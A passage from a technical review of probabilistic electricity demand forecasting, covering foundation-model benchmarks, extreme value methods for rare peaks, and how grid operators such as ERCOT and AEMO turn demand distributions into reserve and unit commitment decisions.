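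*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) examined how models respond to poor weather forecasts. The models forecast demand one day ahead for ISO New England, California ISO and an unnamed utility, with random noise added to the next day's temperatures and other inputs. One unit of noise equals the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each input. The table compares Chronos-2, given extra training on each system's data, with TimesNet, a network built around daily and weekly cycles and trained only on that data.

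| Inputs for the next day | New England, Chronos-2 | New England, TimesNet | California, Chronos-2 | California, TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | 4.02% | 2.55% | 3.08% |
| Exact values | 1.67% | 1.91% | 2.13% | 2.40% |
| 0.5 units of noise | 1.94% | 1.98% | 2.32% | 2.43% |
| 1 unit of noise | 2.46% | 2.19% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| 5 units of noise | 7.29% | 5.17% | 3.75% | 3.72% |

Chronos-2 was better with accurate inputs and TimesNet with noisy ones. With the most noise, both did worse than with no inputs for the next day. Kaljevic and colleagues added the noise only when forecasting, so the models had fitted the strong link between demand and exact temperatures. Training them on weather forecasts of realistic quality would probably avoid much of this loss of accuracy. The noise was also independent from hour to hour, unlike the errors of real weather forecasts.

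Extra training helped more in a test of five older pretrained models. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested them on 2017 and 2018 data from the zones of the Texas grid. Without extra training, their day-ahead errors were between 7.8% and 12.3% of peak demand. After training on the 2017 data, the errors fell to about 3%. The models were given at most two days of history, too little to show the weekly cycle, so their results without extra training are weak evidence about newer models.

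The Texas test also scored whole distributions. Chronos-Bolt had a CRPS of 1.72% after the extra training, against 1.76% for a temporal fusion transformer trained only on Texas data and 2.11% for an older type of network. Pretraining helped most when data were scarce. With a fifth of the training year, the pretrained model TimesFM had an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for the temporal fusion transformer. With the whole year, the errors were 2.8% and 3.2%.

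Obermeier and colleagues reported more favourable results across 54 energy datasets. Without extra training, Chronos-2 had a median error score of 0.472, compared with 0.611 for boosted trees tuned to each dataset. Accuracy was higher for aggregated series such as national demand. The choice of comparison models may partly explain the disagreement with Hertel and colleagues, who also tuned several neural networks on many years of local data.

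Some models may also score well because their training data included the test data. *$t_0$* (2026) points out that a popular test on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria uses data from 2014, which appears twice in a widely used pretraining collection. The paper therefore repeats the test with data from 2024. Live benchmarks such as *Energy-Arena* (2026) and *EnergyBench* (2026) prevent this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, but both test forecasts only one day ahead.

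### From a few days ahead to several weeks

None of these tests goes beyond seven days, and most stop at one, so they give no direct evidence of how well a pretrained model would forecast a system's peak in week 4. The models' ranking could easily change at that range. Chronos-2's advantage in Baden-Württemberg lasted a few hours, and in the noise test it disappeared as the weather inputs got worse. Real weather inputs also get worse over the first two weeks.

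The tests also forecast demand for each hour or quarter-hour, not the daily peak, and the highest hourly 0.9 quantile is usually lower than the 0.9 quantile of the daily peak. The system-wide tests by Hertel et al. and Kaljevic et al. measured only the errors of single-value forecasts, so they don't show whether Chronos-2's quantiles are well calibrated for a large grid. Its good calibration on feeders may not carry over, because feeder errors come mostly from the habits of a few dozen households, while system-wide errors come mostly from regional weather and holidays.

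Large systems also need pretraining less. A new feeder may have a few months of data, while most operators have a decade or more of hourly demand and staff who know the local holidays. For 15 to 60 days ahead, the safer starting point is an additive or boosted model that uses archived weather forecasts, the calendar and a current estimate of the demand level.

A fairer test of pretrained models at this range would give them daily peaks instead of hourly demand. None of these studies did this. Chronos-2 can take in 8,192 values, which would then cover 22 years and include every holiday many times. Newer models may also do better. TimesFM 3.0, released in August 2026, accepts weather and calendar inputs for the days ahead, according to *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026). The version that Kaljevic and colleagues tested used only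 past demand.

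## Estimating rare, very high peaks

Most of the tests described so far stop at the 0.99 quantile or below, but operators often need higher quantiles. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) puts the relevant risk for setting reserves at 0.01% to 0.25%, or quantile levels from 0.9975 to 0.9999. A few years of daily peaks contain almost no examples at those levels, so a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the distribution.

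### Why a few years of data are not enough

Two years contain 730 daily peaks. On average, 73 of them exceed the true 0.9 quantile, about seven exceed the 0.99 quantile and fewer than one exceeds the 0.999 quantile. The chance that none of the 730 exceeds the 0.999 quantile is 0.999 to the power 730, or 48%. For a level that demand exceeds on one day in 3,650, or once in ten years, the chance is 82%, so the highest peak in a two-year record would usually be lower than the level the forecaster wants to estimate.

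The uncertainty in an estimated quantile grows quickly towards the tail. Suppose the 730 peaks are independent and come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A quantile read from the sorted peaks then has a standard error of about 60 MW at level 0.9, 140 MW at 0.99 and 350 MW at 0.999. Real peaks contain less information than 730 independent ones because hot days come in runs. The forecaster also wants the quantile for a particular kind of day. If only 60 of the 730 days were hot working days, on average fewer than one of their peaks would exceed the 0.99 quantile for such days.

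Quantile regression pools information from different kinds of days, but it can't overcome the shortage of very high peaks. At level t, a linear fit with a constant term leaves at most a share 1 − t of past days above the line. With 730 days and a level of 0.999, that is 0.73 of a day, so no day can be above the line. The fitted line is then the one with the lowest average that stays at or above every past peak, and it is the same for 0.999 as for 0.9999.

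### What a distributional assumption adds

A forecaster who assumes a normal distribution can use all 730 peaks to estimate its mean and standard deviation, then calculate the 0.999 quantile as the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations. This reduces the standard error of the quantile estimate from about 350 to 90 MW. But if the true distribution is not normal, the assumption can cause a much larger error. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Both have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

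| Quantile level | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1,280 MW | +1,140 MW |
| 0.99 | +2,330 MW | +2,610 MW |
| 0.999 | +3,090 MW | +4,570 MW |

The two differ by 140 MW at level 0.9, where there are enough data to check the forecast. They differ by almost 1,500 MW at level 0.999, where there are too few data to check it.

### Models of the mean, spread and shape

A generalized additive model for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS) assumes a family of distributions and lets each of its parameters depend on the inputs. For each parameter θ,

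g(θ) = constant + f₁(first input) + f₂(second input) + …,

where the f are smooth curves estimated from the data. The function g keeps the parameter in its permitted range. For a spread, g is usually the logarithm, so that the spread is always positive. The location sets the centre of the distribution and the scale sets its spread. Families with further parameters can also vary the skewness or the heaviness of the tails.

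Suppose the invented system's mean peak is 40,000 MW at 30 °C and rises by 500 MW per degree. Suppose also that its standard deviation is 780 MW at 30 °C and rises by about 10% per degree. At 34 °C the mean is 42,000 MW and the standard deviation is about 1,160 MW. With a normal distribution, the 0.999 quantile rises from 42,400 MW at 30 °C to 45,600 MW at 34 °C. If the standard deviation stayed at 780 MW, the quantile would rise only to 44,400 MW. Lead time can also be an input, so one model could give a narrow distribution for day 1 and a wide one for day 30.

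Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026), in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, tested GAMLSS on day-ahead hourly demand in Germany, Poland and New England. They first corrected the grid operators' published forecasts with a regression on past demand, past forecasts, temperature and the weekday. This cut the average error by 31% in Germany, 32% in Poland and 68% in New England. They used the corrected forecasts as inputs to several probabilistic models and scored the models' forecasts from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025. The table gives the average pinball loss, in MW, over the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles.

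| Model | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors added to the point forecast | 205.8 | 49.3 | 23.5 |
| Linear quantile regression | 201.8 | 48.9 | 22.5 |
| GARCH (spread follows recent errors) | 194.8 | 47.4 | 22.7 |
| Boosted trees for mean and spread (NGBoost) | 220.7 | 55.1 | 25.3 |
| GAMLSS, normal, constant spread | 200.0 | 47.1 | 23.2 |
| GAMLSS, normal, varying spread | 195.2 | 46.9 | 22.0 |
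| GAMLSS, Student's t, varying spread | 195.4 | 46.9 | 21.9 |
| GAMLSS, Johnson's SU, varying spread | 195.5 | 46.9 | 22.0 |

GAMLSS with a varying spread had a loss 2 to 4% lower than quantile regression. Part of this difference may arise because temperature was modelled as a smooth curve in GAMLSS and as a straight line in the quantile regression. GARCH was slightly better in Germany, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better point forecasts mattered more than the choice among the best models. Correcting the German operator's forecast lowered the loss of the normal GAMLSS with varying spread by 8% over all 99 percentiles.

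The choice of distribution made almost no difference, even though Johnson's SU can be both skewed and heavy-tailed. Chęć and colleagues also let the shape parameters depend on the inputs, but this did not improve the forecasts. These results apply only up to the 0.99 quantile of hourly demand, so they don't show which distribution to use at 0.999, where the normal and Student's t distributions differ most.

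### The extreme value distribution for daily maxima

Extreme value theory offers a reason to prefer one family for the daily peak. If many readings are independent and come from the same distribution, the distribution of the highest reading approaches a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution as their number grows. This holds for almost any common distribution of the readings. The formula is

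P(peak ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. It applies where the square bracket is positive. When ξ is zero, it becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution.

The shape parameter ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is negative, the peak has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, there is no limit, but the chance of a higher peak falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the chance falls off more slowly, as a power of x. For normally distributed readings, the distribution of the maximum approaches one with ξ = 0 as the number of readings grows.

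The table shows the effect for a median peak of 40,000 MW and a scale of 600 MW. At this scale, the Gumbel distribution has about the same spread as the invented system's day-ahead forecast.

| Shape | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 40,880 MW | 41,590 MW | 42,030 MW | 42,790 MW |
| 0 | 41,130 MW | 42,540 MW | 43,920 MW | none |
| 0.2 | 41,480 MW | 44,300 MW | 48,710 MW | none |

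### How far daily peaks meet the theorem's conditions

A daily peak is the highest of only 24 or 48 readings, and neighbouring readings are strongly correlated. Demand also follows a daily pattern, so a reading at 4 a.m. has no realistic chance of being the highest. In winter, perhaps three or four evening readings could be. The theorem assumes many independent readings with a common distribution, and daily demand readings are far from meeting those conditions.

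The approximation is rough even under better conditions. Suppose demand in each of the day's 24 hours is independent and normal, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A Gumbel distribution that matches the median and the 0.9 quantile of the daily peak puts the 0.999 quantile about 460 MW too high. If the same hour is always the highest, the peak has that hour's normal distribution, and a Gumbel distribution fitted the same way puts the 0.999 quantile about 1,360 MW too high. Estimating the shape parameter ξ would reduce the error, but the estimate would be negative, which imposes an upper limit that the true distribution doesn't have.

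Shi, Cator and colleagues (2025) discuss the same difficulty for single large customers in *Extreme Value Distributions of Peak Loads for Non-residential Customer Segments*. They note that the assumption that all readings are independent and identically distributed typically fails for real load profiles. Their model instead takes the maximum over a fixed set of busy times and treats only the readings at those times as independent. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true either, and justify the model by how well it fits. The model described the customers' peaks with four parameters, compared with 82 in an earlier formula, and the estimated tail was heavy.

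In the one direct comparison for a national daily peak, a British day-ahead test by Amara-Ouali and colleagues, single-value forecasts were more accurate with a scaled Student's t distribution than with a GEV distribution. The best additive model had an average error of 1.41% with the scaled Student's t and 1.52% with the GEV. When the model used only daily summaries as inputs, the errors were 1.92% and 2.67%. The estimated GEV shape was close to zero, unlike that for the large customers, so a heavy tail at one level of the grid need not appear at another. The test did not score high quantiles, and the scale and shape were the same for every day. The GEV distribution therefore does not help to locate the centre of the forecast, but it is still unknown which distribution has the better 0.999 quantile.

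The GEV distribution can still be a convenient three-parameter family for the daily peak, but the theorem gives little assurance that its tail is right, so it needs the same testing as any other distribution.

### Excesses over a high quantile

A second result from extreme value theory concerns only the highest values. Above a sufficiently high threshold, the amount by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

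P(excess ≤ z) = 1 − (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or 1 − exp(−z/σ) when ξ is zero. The shape has the same meaning as before. A negative ξ limits the excess to −σ/ξ, zero gives an exponential tail and a positive ξ gives a heavy one.

Browell and Fasiolo join this tail to quantile regression. Quantile regression supplies the distribution up to a high level a, where its forecast is q. Above q,

P(peak ≤ x) = a + (1 − a) × P(excess ≤ x − q).

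The two parts meet at q because an excess of zero has a cumulative probability of zero. Solving for x gives the quantile at any level t above a:

q + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − t)/(1 − a))^(−ξ) − 1].

The shape parameter has little effect just above the join and a larger effect further into the tail. Suppose quantile regression gives a 0.95 quantile of 41,500 MW and the excesses above it have a scale of 400 MW. The 0.99 quantile is then 42,050 MW for a shape of −0.2, 42,140 MW for zero and 42,260 MW for 0.2. For the same three shapes, the 0.999 quantile is 42,590, 43,060 and 43,870 MW.

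The main choice is the threshold above which the tail model takes over from quantile regression. A higher threshold suits the theory better but leaves fewer days for estimating the tail. Two years of daily data contain about 37 peaks above the 0.95 quantile and only seven above the 0.99 quantile. Browell and Fasiolo recommend using quantile regression as far into the tail as it remains reliable on held-out data. They let the scale of the tail depend on wind speed, sunshine and expected net load but keep its shape constant, which is sensible when so few peaks exceed the threshold.

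They applied the method to regional net load in Great Britain, where small wind and solar plants that the operator cannot observe add to the uncertainty. The forecasts were calibrated, and sharper than forecasts that used the same tail every day. The forecasts also reduced the total reserve needed for a given risk and identified risky periods that other methods missed. These results are for net load throughout the day, but the same formula can extend a direct model of the daily peak.

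### Extreme quantiles of South African peaks

Maswanganyi, Sigauke and Ranganai (2021), in *Prediction of Extreme Conditional Quantiles of Electricity Demand*, compared quantile regression with an "extremal mixture" model on 6,299 South African daily peaks from January 1997 to May 2014. The mixture model used a smoothed version of past data for the bulk of the distribution and a heavy Pareto tail above it. The table gives the average pinball loss in MW, without the extra factor of 2 in the paper's definition.

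| Quantile level | Additive quantile regression | Nonlinear quantile regression | Mixture with Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 104.6 |
| 0.99 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 2.68 | 3.96 |
| 0.9999 | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.514 |

The mixture did worst at every level. Its 0.99 quantile was too high, since only 20 peaks exceeded it when about 63 should have. With additive quantile regression, 46 peaks exceeded the 0.99 quantile, and with nonlinear quantile regression, 57 did.

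Maswanganyi and colleagues preferred the additive model, mainly because of its CRPS at the three highest levels. They calculated that score by fitting a distribution to each model's series of quantile forecasts, so it measures how well those forecasts describe ordinary demand, which is not the purpose of a 0.999 quantile forecast. The pinball loss is the appropriate score for a single quantile, and the nonlinear model does slightly better on it.

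The comparison is also weaker evidence against Pareto tails than it appears. The study describes no held-out period, so the models seem to have been scored on the data used to fit them. At level 0.9999, a quantile regression on 6,299 days can follow the highest past peaks closely and get a very low loss, regardless of how well it predicts later peaks. The models' only input was time, as a smooth trend in the two regressions and a linear trend in the mixture. Because they left out temperature and weekday, the tail includes ordinary cold working days as well as true surprises. The mixture allowed only a positive shape parameter, whereas Browell and Fasiolo's method can also fit an exponential or bounded tail.

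### Extreme value trees for PJM

The most ambitious use of the GEV distribution for a system's daily peak is by Yu and Tang, who let all three parameters change with the conditions. Instead of smooth curves, they used decision trees:

1. Draw a random sample of past days, allowing repeats. Each day's record contains its peak and the conditions in the hour of the peak, namely PJM's hourly demand forecast, the forecast temperature, the weekday, the day of the month and the month.
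2. Try splitting the days in two at each possible value of each input. Fit a GEV distribution to each group and keep the split under which the observed peaks are most probable.
3. Split the groups again in the same way, but never create one with fewer than 30 peaks.
4. Repeat for 50 trees. For each hour of a new day, find the matching group in every tree and average the 50 estimates of location, scale and shape.

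The trees estimated the parameters of a GEV distribution from weighted averages of the sorted peaks, which is more stable than maximum likelihood in small samples. In a trial with 1,000 artificial peaks, they had a CRPS of 0.677, compared with 0.719 for GAMLSS. Their estimates were also much closer to the true 0.999 quantile than those of a forest that takes quantiles directly from the data. But the artificial peaks came from a GEV distribution, so the trial could not test how well the trees perform when peaks follow a different distribution.

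On PJM's real peaks, the model's average error was 1.84% of the highest demand in 2024, but this measures accuracy only at the centre of the distribution. Yu and Tang credit this accuracy largely to PJM's own forecast. They also tried to fit GAMLSS to the same two years of peaks, but the fitting failed to converge, so they could not compare their model with another model of the tail on real data.

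### The claimed 38% cut in committed capacity

Yu and Tang then used the tail to decide how much capacity PJM should have ready. North American planners aim for no more than one shortage in ten years, which they converted to a daily risk of 1 in 3,650. For each hour of 2024, Yu and Tang set capacity at the matching quantile, about 0.9997, as if the peak were certain to fall in that hour. Summed over the year, this came to 910,052 GWh, 38% less than PJM's 1,470,573 GWh.

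The quantile behind this figure is very uncertain. It is the level that demand exceeds once in 3,650 days, but it is estimated from about 730 peaks, and each tree may use as few as 30 of them. With a median of 40,000 MW and a scale of 600 MW, the quantile is 43,100 MW for a shape parameter of −0.1, 44,700 MW for zero and 47,400 MW for 0.1. Thirty peaks are too few to distinguish between these shapes. Averaging 50 trees reduces the random error but doesn't add any extreme days to the data.

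One test year can't confirm the risk either. Yu and Tang show that their capacity stayed above demand in January and July 2024, two months with high peaks. Even if the true risk were ten times the target, a full year without a shortage would still have a 37% chance.

The baseline is a larger problem because Yu and Tang took PJM's capacity to be the maximum output of all units whose offers cleared in the day-ahead market. This is not a stated requirement, and it includes a unit's full output even if only part of it cleared. It averages 167 GW over the year, more than the year's highest demand of about 153 GW. Against this baseline, capacity that exactly matched demand in every hour, with no reserve, would be a 46% cut.

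Yu and Tang's capacity also averages only 104 GW, 13 GW above average demand, and covers only errors in the demand forecast, not breakdowns or sales to neighbouring grids. A fair test would add capacity for both and compare the total with PJM's actual reserve requirement.

The study's estimate of unserved energy, 32 MWh for the year or 0.04 parts per million of demand, gives no independent support because it comes from the same fitted tail, not from observed shortages. If the tail is too light, both the capacity and the estimated shortfall will be too low. The study makes a good case for adjusting capacity to each day's risk, but not for a saving of 38%.

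### Rare peaks weeks or months ahead

At longer lead times, most of the spread comes from the weather, which affects the tail more than the distribution of the demand model's errors does. *Neural network middle-term probabilistic forecasting of daily power consumption*, by Baviera and Azzone, tests a density model in New England up to a year ahead. The model predicts total daily consumption rather than the daily peak. One part models the trend, season and weekday. A neural network with three hidden units then models the remainder as a normal distribution, predicting its mean and standard deviation from temperature, the calendar and the network's own output for the previous day. Like GAMLSS, it lets the spread vary with the inputs.

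The model was trained on data from 2009 to 2011 and tested on 2012. Using the temperatures that actually occurred, its average error was 1.74%, and its 95% intervals contained 95.8% of the outcomes. For a real forecast, the model used 2,000 temperature series, simulated by joining blocks of roughly a week from past years, and the resulting distributions were averaged. The error rose to 6.01%, no better than the 6.00% of a simple model without weather. The intervals became wider, especially for summer and winter, and contained 94.0% of the outcomes.

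Simulated weather did not improve the central forecast, but it gave the forecast intervals a realistic width. The average of many normal distributions need not be normal, so this approach can also produce a skewed or heavy tail without assuming one. However, coverage of a 95% interval is weak evidence of how accurate the 0.999 quantile is, and daily consumption smooths out the hot afternoon hours that set the peak.

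A forecaster can apply the same approach to the daily peak by running past weather through the demand model, but estimates of rare levels then depend on very few scenarios. Suppose the invented system has 450 weather scenarios for a day in week 5, and the forecaster adds random errors with a standard deviation of 600 MW to the simulated peaks. The hottest scenario gives a peak of 46,000 MW before the errors are added, and all the others give much lower peaks. The 0.999 quantile is then about 46,100 MW and depends almost entirely on that one scenario. A Pareto tail fitted to the highest simulated peaks would use more of the scenarios, but it would still be uncertain because many of the hottest ones would come from the same few heat waves.

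## Committing generating units with a demand distribution

An operator with a good distribution for tomorrow's peak still has to choose one set of generating units to switch on. That choice depends on the distribution, the cost of running short, and the cost of having too much capacity on.

### The unit commitment problem

Unit commitment is the search for the cheapest schedule of starts, stops and output levels that meets demand in every hour. The operator minimises

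start-up costs + the cost of keeping units on + fuel for the electricity they generate,

subject to these constraints:

- In every hour, total output equals demand.
- A unit that is on generates between its minimum and maximum output. A unit that is off generates nothing.
- The combined maximum output of the units that are on is at least demand plus reserve.
- After a start, a unit stays on for its minimum running time. After a stop, it stays off for a minimum time too.

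Traditional unit commitment uses one demand figure for each hour and a fixed reserve, such as the capacity of the largest unit. That reserve is the same on a calm spring day as on a day when storms might end a heat wave.

### The best quantile for a given cost ratio

Suppose the only decision is how much capacity c to have on at the time of the peak. Each MW of shortage costs u, the harm to customers who lose power. Each MW of excess costs e, mainly the fuel that a unit burns just to stay on. If F is the distribution of the peak, one more MW of capacity saves u with probability 1 − F(c) and wastes e with probability F(c). The expected cost is lowest where the two balance:

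u × (1 − F(c)) = e × F(c), so F(c) = u/(u + e).

The best capacity is therefore the quantile of the peak at level u/(u + e). The cost of choosing any given capacity is (u + e) times its pinball loss at that level, so the pinball loss can also measure monetary cost.

For the invented system, let u be $2,000 per MW and e be $20 per MW for the peak hour. The quantile level is u/(u + e) = 2,000/2,020, or about 0.99. One day ahead, the median is 40,000 MW and the standard deviation is 780 MW. If the distribution is normal, the 0.99 quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, or about 41,800 MW.

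| Capacity on | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost in the peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 MW | 50% | $629,000 |
| 41,000 MW | 10% | $95,000 |
| 41,800 MW | 1% | $42,000 |
| 42,400 MW | 0.1% | $48,000 |

The cost rises steeply as capacity falls below the best amount and slowly as it goes above it, so an operator who is unsure of the distribution should commit too much rather than too little. The best capacity isn't very sensitive to the cost of a shortage. If u were $10,000, the quantile level would be 0.998 and the best capacity about 42,250 MW, only 430 MW more. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the same spread would add about 200 MW.

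Seven days ahead, the standard deviation is 1,390 MW and the same ratio gives about 43,200 MW, but only the slowest units need a decision that early.

### What the cost ratio leaves out

The formula covers only the peak hour. If an extra unit has to run for eight hours but is useful in only one of them, each MW of excess costs $160 instead of $20. The level then drops to 0.93 and the best capacity to about 41,130 MW. The unit would also reduce the risk of a shortage in the hours around the peak, so the best capacity is somewhere between this figure and the one for the peak hour alone.

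Units also come in fixed sizes. Suppose 41,500 MW of capacity is already online and the next unit would add 600 MW. Starting it lowers the expected cost of the peak hour from about $46,400 to $43,700. That $2,700 saving would not cover a start that uses $20,000 of fuel, unless the unit is also useful at other times.

Generating units can also break down. Suppose one 1,000 MW unit has a 5% chance of failing before the peak. With 41,800 MW committed, this raises the chance of a shortage from 1% to about 1.7%, and the operator needs to commit about 42,000 MW to bring it back to 1%. The extra 200 MW is far less than the size of the unit because a breakdown causes a shortage only if demand is also fairly high.

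The calculation so far also omits wind and solar. If the error in their combined output has a standard deviation of 900 MW and is independent of the demand error, net load has a standard deviation of about 1,190 MW and a 0.99 quantile about 2,800 MW above the median. An operator who set separate reserves for demand and for renewables would hold 3,900 MW, which assumes that the worst errors in both occur together.

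On some days, the wind and solar forecasts could be further off than the demand forecast, so a distribution for demand alone would make the day look safer than it is. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades the possible forecast errors on the Texas grid two days ahead. For peak hours on 30 August 2026, it graded the possible under-forecast of load as low (under 1,500 MW), the possible over-forecasts of wind and solar as medium (1,500 to 3,000 MW each), and the possible under-forecast of net load as high (more than 4,000 MW).

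### Reserve quantiles, risk limits and scenarios

The simplest way to make fuller use of the demand distribution is to keep the ordinary commitment problem and change only the reserve. The operator plans for the median net load in each hour and sets the reserve at a high quantile of the net-load error, ideally one that varies with the weather and the time of day. This method needs a median and one quantile for each hour, and existing software can solve the resulting commitment problem.

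A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a shortage, for instance to 1%. For a single hour and a fixed amount of available capacity, this means planning for the 0.99 quantile of net load, which implicitly treats a missing MW as 99 times as costly as a spare one. If breakdowns matter, the operator needs the distribution of the margin, which is available capacity minus net load. To limit the probability of a shortage over the whole day, the operator also needs the dependence between hours, which also affects the distribution of the daily peak.

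Scenario optimisation, which engineers call stochastic unit commitment, puts the cost of shortages into the problem itself. The operator chooses one set of starts for the slow units, and each scenario s, with probability p(s), then has its own output levels and its own shortages. The aim is to minimise

start-up and running costs + sum over s of p(s) × (fuel cost in s + u × energy short in s).

The scenarios have to be paths for the whole day, because what a unit or a battery can do in one hour depends on the hours before. Suppose net load has a 10% chance of exceeding power plant capacity by 1,000 MW at 6 p.m., and the same chance at 7 p.m. A battery holds 1,000 MWh and can discharge it in an hour. If the two excesses never fall on the same day, the battery covers both. If they always fall on the same day, 1,000 MWh of demand goes unmet on one day in ten. The hourly distributions are identical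 in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them alone whether to start another unit.

### ERCOT's seven-day model

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, simulates net load and outages for the next 168 hours. Khan (2025), in *Updates on Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*, describes the model, whose steps are roughly these:

1. Take the median forecasts of load, wind and solar for each hour. ERCOT forecasts load itself with models tied to different weather forecasts, and two vendors forecast wind and solar.
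2. Give each forecast a standard deviation for each hour. For wind and solar, this comes from the vendors.
3. Collect past forecast errors from within 30 days of the current date in each of the last three years, and express each as a number of standard deviations, z. The most recent year gets more weight.
4. Sort about 180 past days by the shape of their forecast net load, after adjusting them to today's wind and solar capacity and level of load. Keep the 90 that most resemble the day ahead. Repeat this separately for each of the seven days.
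5. Draw a sequence of z values for load, wind and solar. Multiply each by its standard deviation and add the median.
6. Draw forced outages from a past day at a similar time of year, when outages were within 1,250 MW of their current level. If outages already known for that hour are larger, use those.
7. Calculate net load and the capacity margin for every hour, and repeat many times.

If load has a median of 80,000 MW and a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, a z of 1.5 gives a simulated load of 83,000 MW. If wind has a median of 10,000 MW and the same standard deviation, a z of −1 gives simulated wind of 8,000 MW. Simulated net load is then 75,000 MW, which is 5,000 MW above its median.

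Drawing whole sequences of past errors keeps errors in neighbouring hours consistent, much as the Schaake shuffle does. However, the model chooses similar days separately for each day ahead, so unless some other step links the days, a simulated week would have too few runs of bad days. The model also draws outages without regard to the weather, although severe cold can raise demand and disable plants at the same time. In tests on 2024, actual outages at the longer lead times were at about the 62nd percentile of the simulated ones, so the simulated outages were probably somewhat too small.

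Khan's *Use of Probabilistic Forecasts in Operational Risk Assessment* reported in 2024 that ERCOT still calculated its capacity margin from specific forecasts but was developing a probabilistic version. By June 2025, ERCOT had the model in production and was building a visual dashboard. The model did not yet account for uncertainty from batteries or from customers who respond to prices. This gap matters because ERCOT expected storage to grow from about 6,300 MW in 2024 to 19,400 MW in 2027. Khan also listed the acceptable level of risk as a question still to study, so operators had a distribution of the margin but not yet a settled rule for acting on it.

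ISO New England is trying a weather ensemble as another source of spread. Lutenegger, in *Probabilistic Applications in ISO-NE*, describes a prototype that runs each ensemble member through the operator's solar and load models to get a seven-day capacity margin. ESIG (2026), a group for grid engineers and researchers, lists June 2026 talks on a prototype seven-day load forecast, a roadmap for adopting such methods and limits for planned outages, which suggests that many operators are still at an early stage.

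### Australia's forecast uncertainty measure

In Australia's main market, plant owners decide when to start their own units. The operator, AEMO, influences them through warnings, and if those don't work, it can buy emergency reserves or order plants to run. AEMO compares the forecast reserve, which is available supply minus median demand, with a trigger for each half-hour.

AEMO's triggers for declaring a "lack of reserve" used to depend only on breakdowns. It declared level 1 if the region could not withstand losing its two largest sources of supply one after the other, and level 2 if it could not withstand losing the largest. Level 3 means that reserve has run out. AEMO then added a forecast uncertainty measure to cover errors in forecasts of demand and supply (Akman 2024, *Recent Developments in Probabilistic Forecasts*).

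AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define the measure in terms of a region's excess supply:

excess supply = scheduled capacity + support from neighbouring regions + wind and solar farm output − demand.

The error is the forecast excess minus the actual excess, and the uncertainty measure is the level that this error will not exceed, with 95% confidence. The level 2 trigger is the larger of this measure and the biggest single loss. Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of supply and a forecast demand of 9,100 MW. The 900 MW reserve would cover the loss of a 700 MW unit, but AEMO can still declare a level 2 shortage if the uncertainty measure is 1,000 MW.

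A quantile regression estimates the measure from the lead time, forecast temperature and sunshine, expected wind and solar output, the current mix of coal, gas and hydro, and the date and time. For lead times under 24 hours, it also uses the current error of the demand forecast. AEMO retrains it every quarter, typically on five years of data. The measure is zero beyond 72 hours, so the triggers again depend only on breakdowns, although the forecasts are less certain by then.

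On 26 June 2024, the quantile regression replaced a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions through a chain of probabilities. According to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), this was mostly because the old model ran on an outside vendor's software and AEMO wanted one it could run itself. Adding the date and time made the measure lower at night and higher by day, when solar output is uncertain, and slightly improved the results.

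Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% causes false alarms, which can lead AEMO to prepare or activate emergency reserves that aren't needed. AEMO kept 95% and deferred the question to a later consultation. In that consultation, McCloskey (2026) wrote in *ST PASA Replacement Project*, on behalf of the advocacy group Justice and Equity Centre, that unnecessary declarations have cost consumers a lot. McCloskey accepted that a missed shortage and a false alarm have unequal costs, but wanted settings as close to "risk-neutral" as possible.

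A risk-neutral operator, who minimises expected cost, would choose 50% only if a missing MW cost the same as a spare one. The formula gives 95% when a shortage costs 19 times as much as an excess, for example $2,000 per MW against about $105. Emergency reserves usually cost far more than keeping an ordinary unit on, so a level below 99% is reasonable when deciding whether to buy them. The operator needs figures for both costs to choose the right level.

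AEMO is rebuilding the whole seven-day assessment. According to AEMO's *ST PASA Replacement*, the current system was designed for large thermal plants and can't accurately model batteries or network limits within a region. One workaround counts a battery towards reserve in successive half-hours as if it never ran down, and AEMO acknowledged in 2025 that this overstates reserves.

In the design that Akman presented, the new system would calculate separate margins for demand, for wind and solar farms, and for other generators, then scale them down so that their sum does not exceed the margin for the whole region. This avoids assuming that every error is at its worst at once. AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026) closed on 17 July 2026. AEMO planned to run the old and new systems in parallel from November 2026 and to bring in the new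 guidelines on 31 March 2027. Until then, the 2024 guidelines apply.

### Queensland on 22 January 2024

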